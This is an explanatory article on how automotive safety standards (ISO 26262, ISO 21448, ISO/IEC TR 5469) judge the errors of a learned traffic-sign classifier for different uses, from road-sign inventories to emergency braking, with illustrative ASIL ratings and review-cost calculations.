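# Acceptability of learned perception components for different uses under vehicle safety standards

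## What the safety standards ask of a perception component

A perception component is the part of a vehicle's software that uses signals from cameras, radar or other sensors to identify things around the vehicle, such as a car ahead, a lane marking or a sign with a limit of 50. Many perception components are learned classifiers, which are programs that assign inputs such as images to classes using rules fitted to labelled examples rather than written by hand. Learned classifiers make errors even when nothing in them has broken. Whether a manufacturer can accept those errors depends on what the vehicle does with the output.

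The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the two main relevant standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns functions that can cause harm even without a fault. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

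The consequences of a classifier's errors depend on how it is used, even when its accuracy stays the same. For example, a road authority could use a hypothetical traffic-sign classifier that is right on 95% of signs to make an inventory of its signs. A car maker could use the same classifier to show the driver the current speed limit, to help keep the car within that limit, or as part of a function that brakes the car without the driver's input.

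### What "right on 95% of signs" measures

For each image, a classifier of this kind scores every class on its list and outputs the one with the highest score. Testers run it on images whose true class they know and count how often its output matches. The invented counts below describe a test on 1,000 images, each showing one sign.

| True class | Output "stop" | Output "speed limit" | Output "other sign" | Total |
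|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Speed limit | 4 | 290 | 6 | 300 |
| Other sign | 20 | 10 | 620 | 650 |
| Total | 64 | 302 | 634 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right. Here that is 40 + 290 + 620 out of 1,000, or 95%.

Precision and recall describe one class at a time. Recall is the share of real objects that the classifier reports. It found 40 of the 50 stop signs, so its recall for stop signs is 80%. The 10 it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. The classifier reported 64 stop signs, of which 40 were real, so its precision for stop signs is 62.5%. The other 24 are false positives. Both figures are around 96% for speed limits. Speed limits are six times as common as stop signs in this test, so they affect the accuracy much more.

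Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program recognizes a rare class. A cruder program that never output "stop" but got every other sign right would also score 950 out of 1,000, even though its recall for stop signs would be zero.

The table also omits some errors. It pools all speed limits into one class, so it doesn't show whether the classifier confuses 30 with 80. Every test image shows a sign, whereas a camera in a moving car mostly records road, vehicles and buildings. The table therefore has no row for cases where the classifier mistakes something else, such as an advertisement on the back of a lorry, for a sign.

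More training will reduce such errors, but probably not to zero. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US bodies that advise government on science and engineering, gives several reasons. Images can be ambiguous, especially at a distance, in low light or in fog. The training images may not cover all the conditions of use, and people may have labelled some of them wrongly. Learning methods also tend to favour common cases over rare ones, and they can pick up accidental associations. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The report concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that the design of the whole system has to allow for this.

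### Faults, and functions that do harm without one

The classifier might fail to report a stop sign because of a fault, such as a memory error in the car's computer or a programming mistake that scrambles the image before it reaches the classifier. ISO 26262 covers such faults under the term "malfunctioning behaviour", which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes as including failures and any unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". Engineers working to ISO 26262 identify hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and rate them. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be, from "quality management" (QM) at the bottom through the safety integrity levels ASIL A to D.

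Snow on the sign can also make the classifier output the wrong class, even though it runs exactly as its developers built it. ISO 26262 offers little help in this case because nothing has departed from the design. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) confirms that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

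ISO 21448 covers the snow case. ISO's list of causes of harm without a fault includes a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly and a lack of robustness when sensor inputs or conditions vary. It adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. Its overview of which standard covers each cause assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 alone. ISO separates these insufficiencies from systematic faults because the countermeasures differ, though it accepts that a badly learned rule could be considered a systematic fault. Reviewing the code may uncover a programming mistake, but it will not reveal that the training set had no snow in it. A car that brakes on the output of a learned classifier needs countermeasures for both.

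Both standards define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury to people. A wrong entry in the road authority's inventory may cost money, but it carries risk only if somebody could get hurt because of it. A risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards, so the threshold is a matter of judgement.

Koopman and Widen consider this definition too narrow for driverless cars. They cite robotaxis in San Francisco that obstructed emergency crews. The delays put people at risk, although nobody definitively showed that the incidents had injured anyone. They contrast the ISO definitions with UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that also counts damage to property and the environment as loss. They also note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks of separate hazards. For a braking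 function in a car with a driver, injury is clearly the main concern and the narrower definition seems workable, but the point about adding up risks still applies.

### Scope and current editions

In series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, ISO 21448 applies to functions for which "proper situational awareness is essential to safety" and comes from complex sensors and processing algorithms. It applies especially to emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1 (driver assistance) to level 5 (full automation). The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and older functions, such as airbags, that already have trusted design and testing methods.

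The braking function is therefore clearly in scope. The inventory is outside both standards because it is a database, not a vehicle function. The speed-limit display is harder to place because the driver can also see the road and still controls the speed. A function that adjusts the speed automatically falls much more clearly under ISO 21448.

Both standards are under revision, but ISO 26262:2018 and ISO 21448:2022 are still in force as of October 2026. The revision of ISO 21448 began on October 14, 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute. ISO has registered a second edition to replace the 2022 one, and it opened the study of a working draft on July 3, 2026.

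Work on parts of ISO 26262 is further along. ISO closed the comment period on a working draft of Part 1, the vocabulary, on March 3, 2026. It lists October 14, 2026 as the start of a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. The scope of the Part 8 draft still excludes the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, and the scope of the ISO 21448 project repeats the 2022 text. The two standards therefore look likely to keep their separate scopes, although drafts can change.

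### From a misclassified sign to an injury

ISO 21448 contains an example close to the sign classifier. A car is on a highway, and its automatic emergency braking (AEB), a function that brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision, takes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The car brakes. In the terms of the standard, the sequence runs as follows:

1. A triggering condition occurs. This is a specific condition of the driving scenario, here whatever circumstance leads to the misidentification. It could be a large sign that stands straight ahead of the car on a bend.
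2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability. For this example ISO suggests low accuracy of perception or misclassification by the algorithm.
3. The perception component produces a wrong output, "vehicle ahead". ISO calls this an output insufficiency.
4. The output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, which brakes hard on an open road.
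5. The behaviour creates a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Another vehicle could run into the car from behind.
6. Harm follows if the situation allows it, for example because a car is following closely, and if nobody gains control of the situation in time.

ISO's example ends with the braking. The last two steps draw on *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), which analyses an automated speed-control feature and includes a collision from behind among its hazards.

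The chain from a camera error to harm can break at several points. If the car also has radar, and brakes only when radar and camera agree, the camera's error cannot make it brake by itself. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, as opposed to a single-point one, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the car does brake hard but the following driver has kept a good distance, the braking may cause only a fright. A developer can therefore reduce the risk without improving the classifier.

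It also matters whether an insufficiency is one of specification or performance. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process appropriately because nobody included it in the specification. This is an insufficiency of specification, and more training images of the signs already listed will not fix it. If the sign is listed but the classifier still misses it at dusk, that is a performance insufficiency.

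*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the definitions behind the chain are circular. Hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all rest on the term "hazardous behaviour", which the standard does not define, and any attempt to define it from the other terms leads back to the start. This is a problem for anyone who wants to quantify the terms. It also means that nobody can tell from the sign classifier alone whether its errors amount to a functional insufficiency. ISO allows for this by calling an insufficiency "potential" until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The missed stop signs in the table could qualify as a functional insufficiency in a car that brakes for stop signs, but not if the classifier is used to compile an inventory of signs.

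### Known and unknown scenarios

The same error can be harmless in one driving scenario and dangerous in another, so ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas. The examples for the sign classifier in a braking function are illustrative.

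| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A clean stop sign in daylight, which the classifier gets right in tests |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun behind a sign, which testers have seen to cause wrong braking |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A picture of a sign on a lorry, which nobody has thought of and which makes the car brake |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An untested sign design that the classifier happens to handle well |

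The work concentrates on areas 2 and 3, the known and unknown hazardous scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains, from the text of the standard, that developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of the known hazardous scenarios and reduce it by changing the function. They cannot do this for scenarios they do not know, so they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from those is low enough.

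Shrinking the hazardous areas is only part of the goal. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of a path-planning component, describes the overall goal as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, but Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios and not their risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be, so removing a hundred very rare scenarios may improve safety less than fixing one that comes up on every commute.

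The areas fit into a longer sequence of activities, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima summarise. The developer first specifies the function and the conditions under which it should work, then identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria, which state how much risk counts as reasonable. The developer then looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, tests the known scenarios and searches for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any of these stages, the function has to change. Monitoring continues after release, because new triggering conditions may be discovered and traffic rules may change. The perception component matters at nearly every stage, but always through its effect on the vehicle's behaviour.

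### Why no single accuracy figure is enough

No step in this sequence sets an accuracy above which a classifier is acceptable. Even the examples in ISO 21448 use placeholders instead of numbers, as in a reasonable risk of one accident per X km or an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. The developer has to supply the values for the function and market in question.

Accuracy counts all errors equally. In emergency braking, a false negative means the car may not brake for an obstacle, which endangers whoever is in front. The car may also brake for nothing because of a false positive, endangering whoever is behind. There is no reason to expect these two errors to be equally likely or equally severe.

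Accuracy also does not reflect the order in which errors occur. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that an object detector can safely miss an obstacle in one camera image, because the car can brake harder a moment later. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, the car may hit it. They criticise ISO 21448 for lacking the concepts to describe such sequences.

Suppose the camera takes ten images of each sign as the car approaches, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of all images. If the errors were independent, it would get all ten images of a sign wrong about once in ten trillion approaches. If it is instead wrong on every image of the same 5% of signs, the dirty and tilted ones, the function gets no correct output at one sign in twenty. Accuracy is 95% in both cases. Real classifiers probably fall somewhere in between, but successive images of one sign share the same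 dirt and light, so it is risky to assume independence.

Finally, errors can cluster in the situations where they do most harm. Rain makes signs and vehicles harder to recognise and also lengthens the stopping distance, but an error rate averaged over all weather conditions does not show this dependence. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence if they want to argue that a risk is low because the dangerous scenario is rare.

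Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose starting from the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle in a given scenario and deriving the patterns of error that would produce it, such as the detector missing an obstacle for too long in total during an approach. The requirement on the learned component then limits how often those patterns may occur.

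## Tracing the classifier's errors to possible harm

To trace an error to harm, a developer first lists, for each use, who or what acts on the output, how fast, with what authority, and who can correct a mistake. The entries below are plausible assumptions about the traffic-sign classifier, and a real product could differ.

| Use | Who or what acts on the output | How fast | With what authority | Who can correct an error |
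|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Staff of the road authority | Days or weeks | They can order an inspection or a new sign | Anyone who checks the entry against the photograph |
| Speed-limit display | The driver | Seconds | The display has no control over the car | The driver, who can see the sign and the road |
| Speed assistance | Software that sets the car's speed | Seconds | Gentle acceleration and braking | The driver, with either pedal |
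| Braking function | Software that operates the brakes | A fraction of a second | Up to full braking | The driver, if there is time, and the drivers behind |

The usefulness of the last column depends on speed and authority. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres per second, so a driver following closely has very little room to react to hard braking. By contrast, a clerk who doubts an inventory entry can check the photograph again a week later.

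The analysis in ISO 26262 starts from an "item", which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes as the system or array of systems that implements a function at vehicle level. For the braking function, the item includes the camera, the classifier, the software that decides when to brake, and the brakes. The classifier gets no rating of its own at this stage.

### From an error to a hazardous event

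The developer then works out how the classifier's errors could affect the vehicle's behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do this with a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended behaviour. For an automated speed control, they identify braking that stops too early, is too weak or is too hard, as well as unintended acceleration. The resulting hazards are running into another vehicle and being hit from behind.

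The sign classifier can cause similar deviations. The car may fail to brake at a stop sign that the classifier misses, brake hard for one that isn't there, or accelerate in a village if the classifier reads 30 as 80. A hazardous event is such behaviour in a situation where it can hurt someone, such as failing to brake at a stop sign while a lorry is crossing ahead.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate the conditions that affect what the sensors record from those that affect whether wrong behaviour leads to harm. An obstacle's colour can change the camera image without affecting a collision, while road friction, at least in their simplified model, affects only the collision. Some conditions, including the presence of the obstacle itself, affect both.

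To rate a hazardous event, the developer needs only the conditions that affect harm, such as traffic, speed and grip. The developer considers faded paint on a sign later, when looking for the causes of the classifier's error. Rain belongs in both analyses because it can reduce grip and also cause errors.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* places this rating in the concept phase, so it can come before any classifier is trained.

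- Severity (S) is the harm that the event could cause to people.
- Exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in the situation in which the behaviour would be dangerous.
- Controllability (C) is how well the people involved can still avoid the harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) specifies an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training.

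| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
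| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The three classes together give the ASIL or QM:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
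| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

A shortcut for finding the ASIL is to add the class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. This works only if all three classes are at least 1, because the table has no entries for class 0.

Exposure describes the driving situation rather than the error. For unwanted braking on a motorway, the developer estimates how often another car follows closely. How often the classifier mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign does not affect exposure.

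Even then, exposure depends on more than the roads. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* discusses a model that multiplies the expected values of exposure, severity and controllability. The exposure figures came from experienced human drivers who followed a prescribed route, and the severity and controllability figures came from simulation. The objection is that exposure also depends on the automated driving system. A car that keeps longer gaps or avoids certain roads meets different situations from those the human drivers met.

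### Ratings for the sign classifier

The ratings below are illustrative.

| Use | Hazardous event | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | None, because the database controls no vehicle | – | – | – | Outside ISO 26262 |
| Speed-limit display | The display shows 80 in a 30 zone, and the driver speeds up and hits a pedestrian | S3 | E3 | C0 | No ASIL |
| Speed assistance | The car itself speeds up in a 30 zone and hits a pedestrian | S3 | E3 | C1 | ASIL A |
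| Braking function, false negative | The car does not brake for a stop sign while traffic is crossing | S3 | E3 | C2 | ASIL B |
| Braking function, false positive | The car brakes hard on a motorway with another car close behind | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |

All four vehicle events could kill someone, so each is rated S3. Their ratings differ mainly because of controllability. A wrong number on a display doesn't move the car, and the driver would have to ignore what the street looks like to act on it, so C0 is defensible. Speed assistance can accelerate the car, but if it does so gently, nearly every driver should notice and brake, which supports C1.

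A missed stop sign is harder to rate, because a driver who is watching the road will stop anyway, as in a car without the function, but one who has come to rely on the function may not. C2 is a compromise. For unwanted braking, the driver behind has to react, with no warning except the brake lights. Cars are also very often followed closely on motorways, which explains the E4 rating. If the car braked to a complete stop, C3 might be more realistic and would lead to ASIL D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples, placing some types of unintended braking at ASIL C and certain types of unwanted deceleration at ASIL D.

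Other analysts could reasonably choose different classes, and a difference of one class can matter a great deal. If drivers tend to trust the display and the developer rates the same event C1, it gets ASIL A.

The rating also depends on the design of the braking function. If the developer limits braking to brief, mild deceleration, a collision from behind would be less severe and easier to avoid, perhaps S2 and C1, and the rating for the false positive would fall from ASIL C to ASIL A. However, mild braking may not stop the car in time at a real stop sign.

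### What an ASIL requires

For each hazardous event rated above QM, the developer writes a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement for the item, such as "the car shall not brake hard without a reason". *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that a goal is usually meant to prevent the malfunction, reduce its severity or make it easier for the driver to control. The goal has the same ASIL as its event, and the requirements derived from the goal inherit that ASIL. In the example, a requirement against false stop signs would have ASIL C, and one against missed stop signs would have ASIL B.

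An ASIL demands rigour in areas such as testing techniques and types of documentation, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). The standard grades each method at each ASIL: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation for or against. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 such methods for software. It also states the assumption behind them, that adequate rigour in development can reduce the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

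That assumption concerns faults. The ratings above did not depend on the classifier's 95% accuracy and would have been the same at 99.9%. An ASIL sets no limit on misclassifications, so a developer could apply every method recommended for ASIL C and the trained network could still miss 10 of the 50 stop signs in the test.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) also criticises the scheme, because ISO 26262 represents risk only implicitly, through the three parameters, and because the ASIL combines how much to reduce the risk with how far to trust the measures that reduce it. ISO 21448 doesn't offer a separate scheme, since its clause on risk evaluation mostly refers back to ISO 26262. Both standards therefore use the same three scales, but the scales lead to different conclusions in each.

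### Why QM does not mean harmless

A QM rating means that a hazardous event calls for no particular safety measures beyond normal engineering practice, but the event can still be relevant to safety. Half of the table's 36 entries are QM, and three of those have severity S3, where survival is uncertain. These three are QM only because the situation is rare, or because it is fairly rare and people can usually cope with it.

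Suppose the classifier labels a warning sign at a level crossing as a stop sign, and the braking function halts the car on the tracks while a train approaches. Severity is S3. Controllability is plausibly C2, because the driver can normally drive off. Exposure is E1, because a car is very rarely on the tracks when a train is approaching. Together, these ratings give QM.

According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima's summary, ISO 21448 instead requires the developer to analyse the potential causes of a hazard if its severity is above S0 and its controllability is above C0. Otherwise the risk counts as reasonable. The developer still evaluates exposure, but a low exposure class does not end the analysis. All 18 QM entries in the table have severity and controllability classes of at least 1, so they all need this analysis under ISO 21448.

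The errors of learned components can cluster in dangerous situations. A classifier that confuses level-crossing signs with stop signs makes that error at level crossings, whereas a random hardware fault is no more likely there than elsewhere. Low exposure to such situations therefore reduces the risk less than it seems to.

### Hands-off driving near a motorway

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm analyse such a case in a level 2 system, in which the car controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. The system's hands-off feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Motorways are the feature's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is specified to work. The feature is available only when a perception component determines that the car is inside the ODD.

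The car is on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to one, but lies outside the ODD. The perception component wrongly determines that the car is on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong trajectory, and the car leaves its lane and collides with a vehicle or an object.

Abbaspour and colleagues carry out two analyses of this scenario:

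| | Hazard analysis under ISO 26262 | Analysis under ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2 | S2 |
| Exposure | E2 | Not part of the rating |
| Controllability | C2 | C2 |
| Result | QM, with no safe state required | Residual-risk assessment required |

The QM rating under ISO 26262 depends on exposure. With the same severity and controllability, E3 would have given ASIL A and E4 would have given ASIL B. Abbaspour and colleagues also justify QM on the grounds that the driver is responsible for making sure the feature is active only where it should be.

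They then trace the event back through a tree of causes and show how a hidden problem in the component's learning could contribute to it. To continue the example, they assume that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, so they require diverse sensing methods to confirm that the car is inside the ODD. They recommend that developers prioritize avoiding false positives. This makes sense because a false positive could lead the driver to let go of the wheel on a road outside the ODD, while a false negative only deprives the driver of a convenience.

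Abbaspour and colleagues require the assessment in some passages if severity *and* controllability are above zero, and in others if severity *or* controllability is. Their table of results has "and", which also matches Czarnecki and Kuwajima's account of the standard, so "and" is very probably right. For the speed-limit display, which is rated S3 and C0, this means the risk counts as reasonable and the analysis can stop, whereas under "or" it would have to continue.

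Because of the same slip, they suggest that ISO 26262 has no hazard to address when either value is class 1. This contradicts the ASIL table, which gives ASIL B for S3, E4 and C1.

The case is an analysis on paper. Abbaspour and colleagues report no crashes, measured error rate or trials with drivers, and the excessive risk is an assumption. An assessment could conclude that the residual risk is acceptable. The case shows only that a developer who stops at QM would never carry out that assessment. The mechanism is credible, however. The National Academies independently warn that a detector of the operating domain will make errors if it relies on a learned component, and that these errors could threaten safety.

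### Whether a supervising driver is enough

Many developers would object that a level 2 system has a supervising driver whose job is to correct such errors. Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that this expectation is the usual justification for a QM rating. The objection is somewhat reasonable, because the driver in their scenario is awake, sits behind the wheel and can take over the steering at any time.

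They reply that drivers may not know the exact conditions under which hands-off driving is safe. When the car offers the feature, the driver has some reason to believe that the car has checked those conditions. If the car is wrong, the driver is supposed to correct the error even though the offer implied that the conditions were met.

The disagreement is about the controllability class. If driver supervision reliably prevented the harm, the right class would be C0, and ISO 21448 would require no further analysis. A developer who chooses C2 has accepted that some drivers will fail to prevent the harm, and can't then cite driver supervision to dismiss the remaining risk. Evidence on how quickly hands-off drivers notice and correct a wrong trajectory would do more to resolve the disagreement than a statement about who is responsible.

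Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver and cannot apply directly to driverless vehicles. They propose supplementing controllability with two measures. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system in time to reach a safe state, and "predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. They also want developers to compare the fallback claimed in the design with what tests show is achievable in a given scene. Conditions such as sun glare can make the two differ. In the sign example, glare could both hide the stop sign and impair a camera-based fallback. ISO has not adopted these proposals.

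### Grading AI by its role and its technology

Severity, exposure and controllability describe the situation on the road, not whether the component is a learned classifier or a handwritten program. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2024, adds that distinction. It covers AI and functional safety in all industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged.

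TR 5469 gives an example scheme with two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes the AI's role in relation to a safety function, which keeps equipment in a safe state or brings it to one. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the road example.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The sign classifier in the braking function |
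| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | A learned check that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A learned tool that generates braking rules |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A learned tool that suggests test images to engineers |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Speed assistance that changes how often emergency braking is needed |
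| D | Not part of a safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A speed-limit display on a separate computer |

The technology class describes how far existing safety methods cover the AI. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

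Together, the two scales give a rough guide to what is feasible. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs a suitable set of extra requirements, and for Class III no adequate set was known when TR 5469 appeared. The sign classifier in the braking function is therefore viable only if its developer can justify placing it in Class II. At level D, existing methods of risk reduction are enough for any class. Level D is also the only level at which the system may keep learning during operation. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which aims to give plant operators a better picture of hydrogen leaks, mentions this continued learning as an advantage in complex environments.

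Level D means that the AI cannot interfere with a safety function. Neither Level D nor QM means that the AI is harmless. The display on its separate computer cannot disturb the brakes, but it can still show a speed limit of 80 in a 30 zone to a driver who believes it.

The levels in TR 5469 also don't fit road vehicles perfectly. TR 5469 takes its definition of a safety function from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, whereas ISO 26262 rates hazards from any electronic function of the car. Speed assistance could therefore be at level C under TR 5469, because it isn't protecting anyone, and still have an ASIL under ISO 26262 because it can hurt someone. A developer can use the levels to decide how much to distrust the technology, but still needs to do the hazard analysis.

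Before the scheme was published, Ladkin (2022) wrote in a message to a system safety mailing list, *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, that he had previously argued that the drafters had misunderstood the problem. He pointed to research at Cambridge in which the same training data, presented in a different order, produced neural networks that behaved differently. If so, a developer who wants to place the sign classifier in Class II has to examine the particular network that will go into the car as well as its training images.

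TR 5469 informs developers but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. BSI, the British standards body, says in its notice of the proposal that this is needed because existing cross-industry standards don't comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems. BSI adds that ISO/PAS 8800 had already drawn on TR 5469. The successor began as a single document, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* shows that this project ended at the working-draft stage on May 6, 2024. The successor now has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples.

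None of the three appears to be in force as of October 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* still lists the requirements as a project, and DIN lists the guidance as one too. The requirements will apply together with each industry's functional safety standard, so a car maker would still need ISO 26262 and its ratings.

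## Uses in which people can correct the errors: asset inventory and speed limits

Staff can check an inventory entry against its photograph, and a driver can check the speed-limit display against road signs. More errors may therefore be acceptable in these uses than in a function that brakes the car. How many more depends on whether people notice the errors and how much time and attention checking takes.

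### Weighing errors against the cost of review

An inventory can contain several kinds of error, and they do not all cost the same.

| Error | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | The list has no entry for a warning sign behind a tree | Nobody schedules an inspection or a replacement |
| Mislabelled sign | A 30 sign is in the list as an 80 sign | Staff order the wrong replacement |
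| Invented sign | An advertisement is in the list as a stop sign | A crew makes a wasted trip, or staff believe that a junction has a stop sign when it has none |

Reviewing an entry is worthwhile if the expected cost of leaving it alone is higher than the cost of the review:

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that an entry is wrong, L is the cost of an error that stays in the list, and c is the cost of reviewing one entry. If a review costs €1 and an uncorrected error costs €20 on average (both figures are invented), staff should review any entry with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

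A list of 100,000 signs might include 5,000 that the classifier mislabelled or invented. Staff could review the 10,000 entries with the lowest confidence scores. If these contain 70% of the errors, staff correct 3,500 and 1,500 remain, which raises the list's accuracy from 95% to 98.5%.

| Entries | Wrong entries | Share wrong | Cost of reviewing all | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
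| 10,000 least certain | 3,500 | 35% | €10,000 | €2.86 |
| Other 90,000 | 1,500 | 1.7% | €90,000 | €60 |

At €20 per error, the first review costs €10,000 and saves €70,000. Reviewing everything else would cost €90,000 and save only €30,000. Staff should still continue past the first 10,000 entries, because the next few thousand are probably wrong more often than the 1.7% average for the rest. They should stop when fewer than one in 20 entries in a batch are wrong.

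An average cost of €20 is also too crude for some signs. In the invented test on 1,000 images, the classifier reported 64 stop signs, of which 24 were something else. At the same rates, a list of 100,000 entries would contain 6,400 reported stop signs, 2,400 of them wrong. Checking all of these, whatever their confidence scores, would cost €6,400 and find almost half of the list's 5,000 errors. Real stop signs listed under another label are much harder to find, because there would be only about 1,000 of them among the other 93,600 entries.

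### Auditing a random sample

The figure of 1,500 remaining errors depends on the assumption that the least certain entries hold 70% of the errors. Learned classifiers can be confident and wrong. If the confidence scores did not help find errors, the 10,000 reviewed entries would hold only a tenth of them, and 4,500 would remain. Staff can also miss errors in the entries they review. If the 70% figure is right but they miss one in ten of those errors, 1,850 remain.

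To find out, the authority can draw a random sample from the 90,000 unreviewed entries and check every entry in it. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 17 wrong entries if 1,500 errors are left, and about 50 if 4,500 are left. If the sample contains 17, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1% to 2.7%, or roughly 900 to 2,400 wrong entries. Even the upper figure is below the 5% at which further review would pay for itself, so the authority can stop reviewing.

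A sample of 1,000 would contain only a few dozen stop signs, which is too few to judge them separately. Unless the authority has already checked every stop-sign entry, it should draw an additional sample from those entries alone.

The review and this audit check only entries on the list, so neither can reveal a sign that the classifier missed. The authority has to pick random stretches of road and have someone record every sign there without seeing the list. Comparing this record with the list gives the share of signs that the classifier missed. Without this step, an authority could have a list with almost no wrong entries and still not know about thousands of its signs.

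### What studies of sign inventories have found

Tabernik and Skočaj's *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) reported error rates below 3% and called this sufficient for managing sign inventories. The study used 6,957 photographs that a company had taken from a vehicle on Slovenian roads to maintain the sign inventory. These show 13,239 signs in 200 categories, whereas earlier datasets mostly covered the few dozen kinds of sign that matter for driver assistance. Tabernik and Skočaj trained a neural network on 5,254 of the photographs and tested it on the other 1,703. They kept all photographs of the same physical sign in the same set, so the network could not score well just by remembering a particular sign.

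On these inventory photographs, the network missed 3.5% of the signs, averaged over the categories. The threshold for reporting a sign was extremely low, so a setting with fewer false reports would probably miss more. The miss rate was below 3% only when the smallest signs were excluded; among signs at least 40 pixels in size, it was 2.6%. For roads with 100,000 signs, a miss rate of 3.5% would leave 3,500 out of the list, more than twice the 1,500 wrong entries that remain in the example after review.

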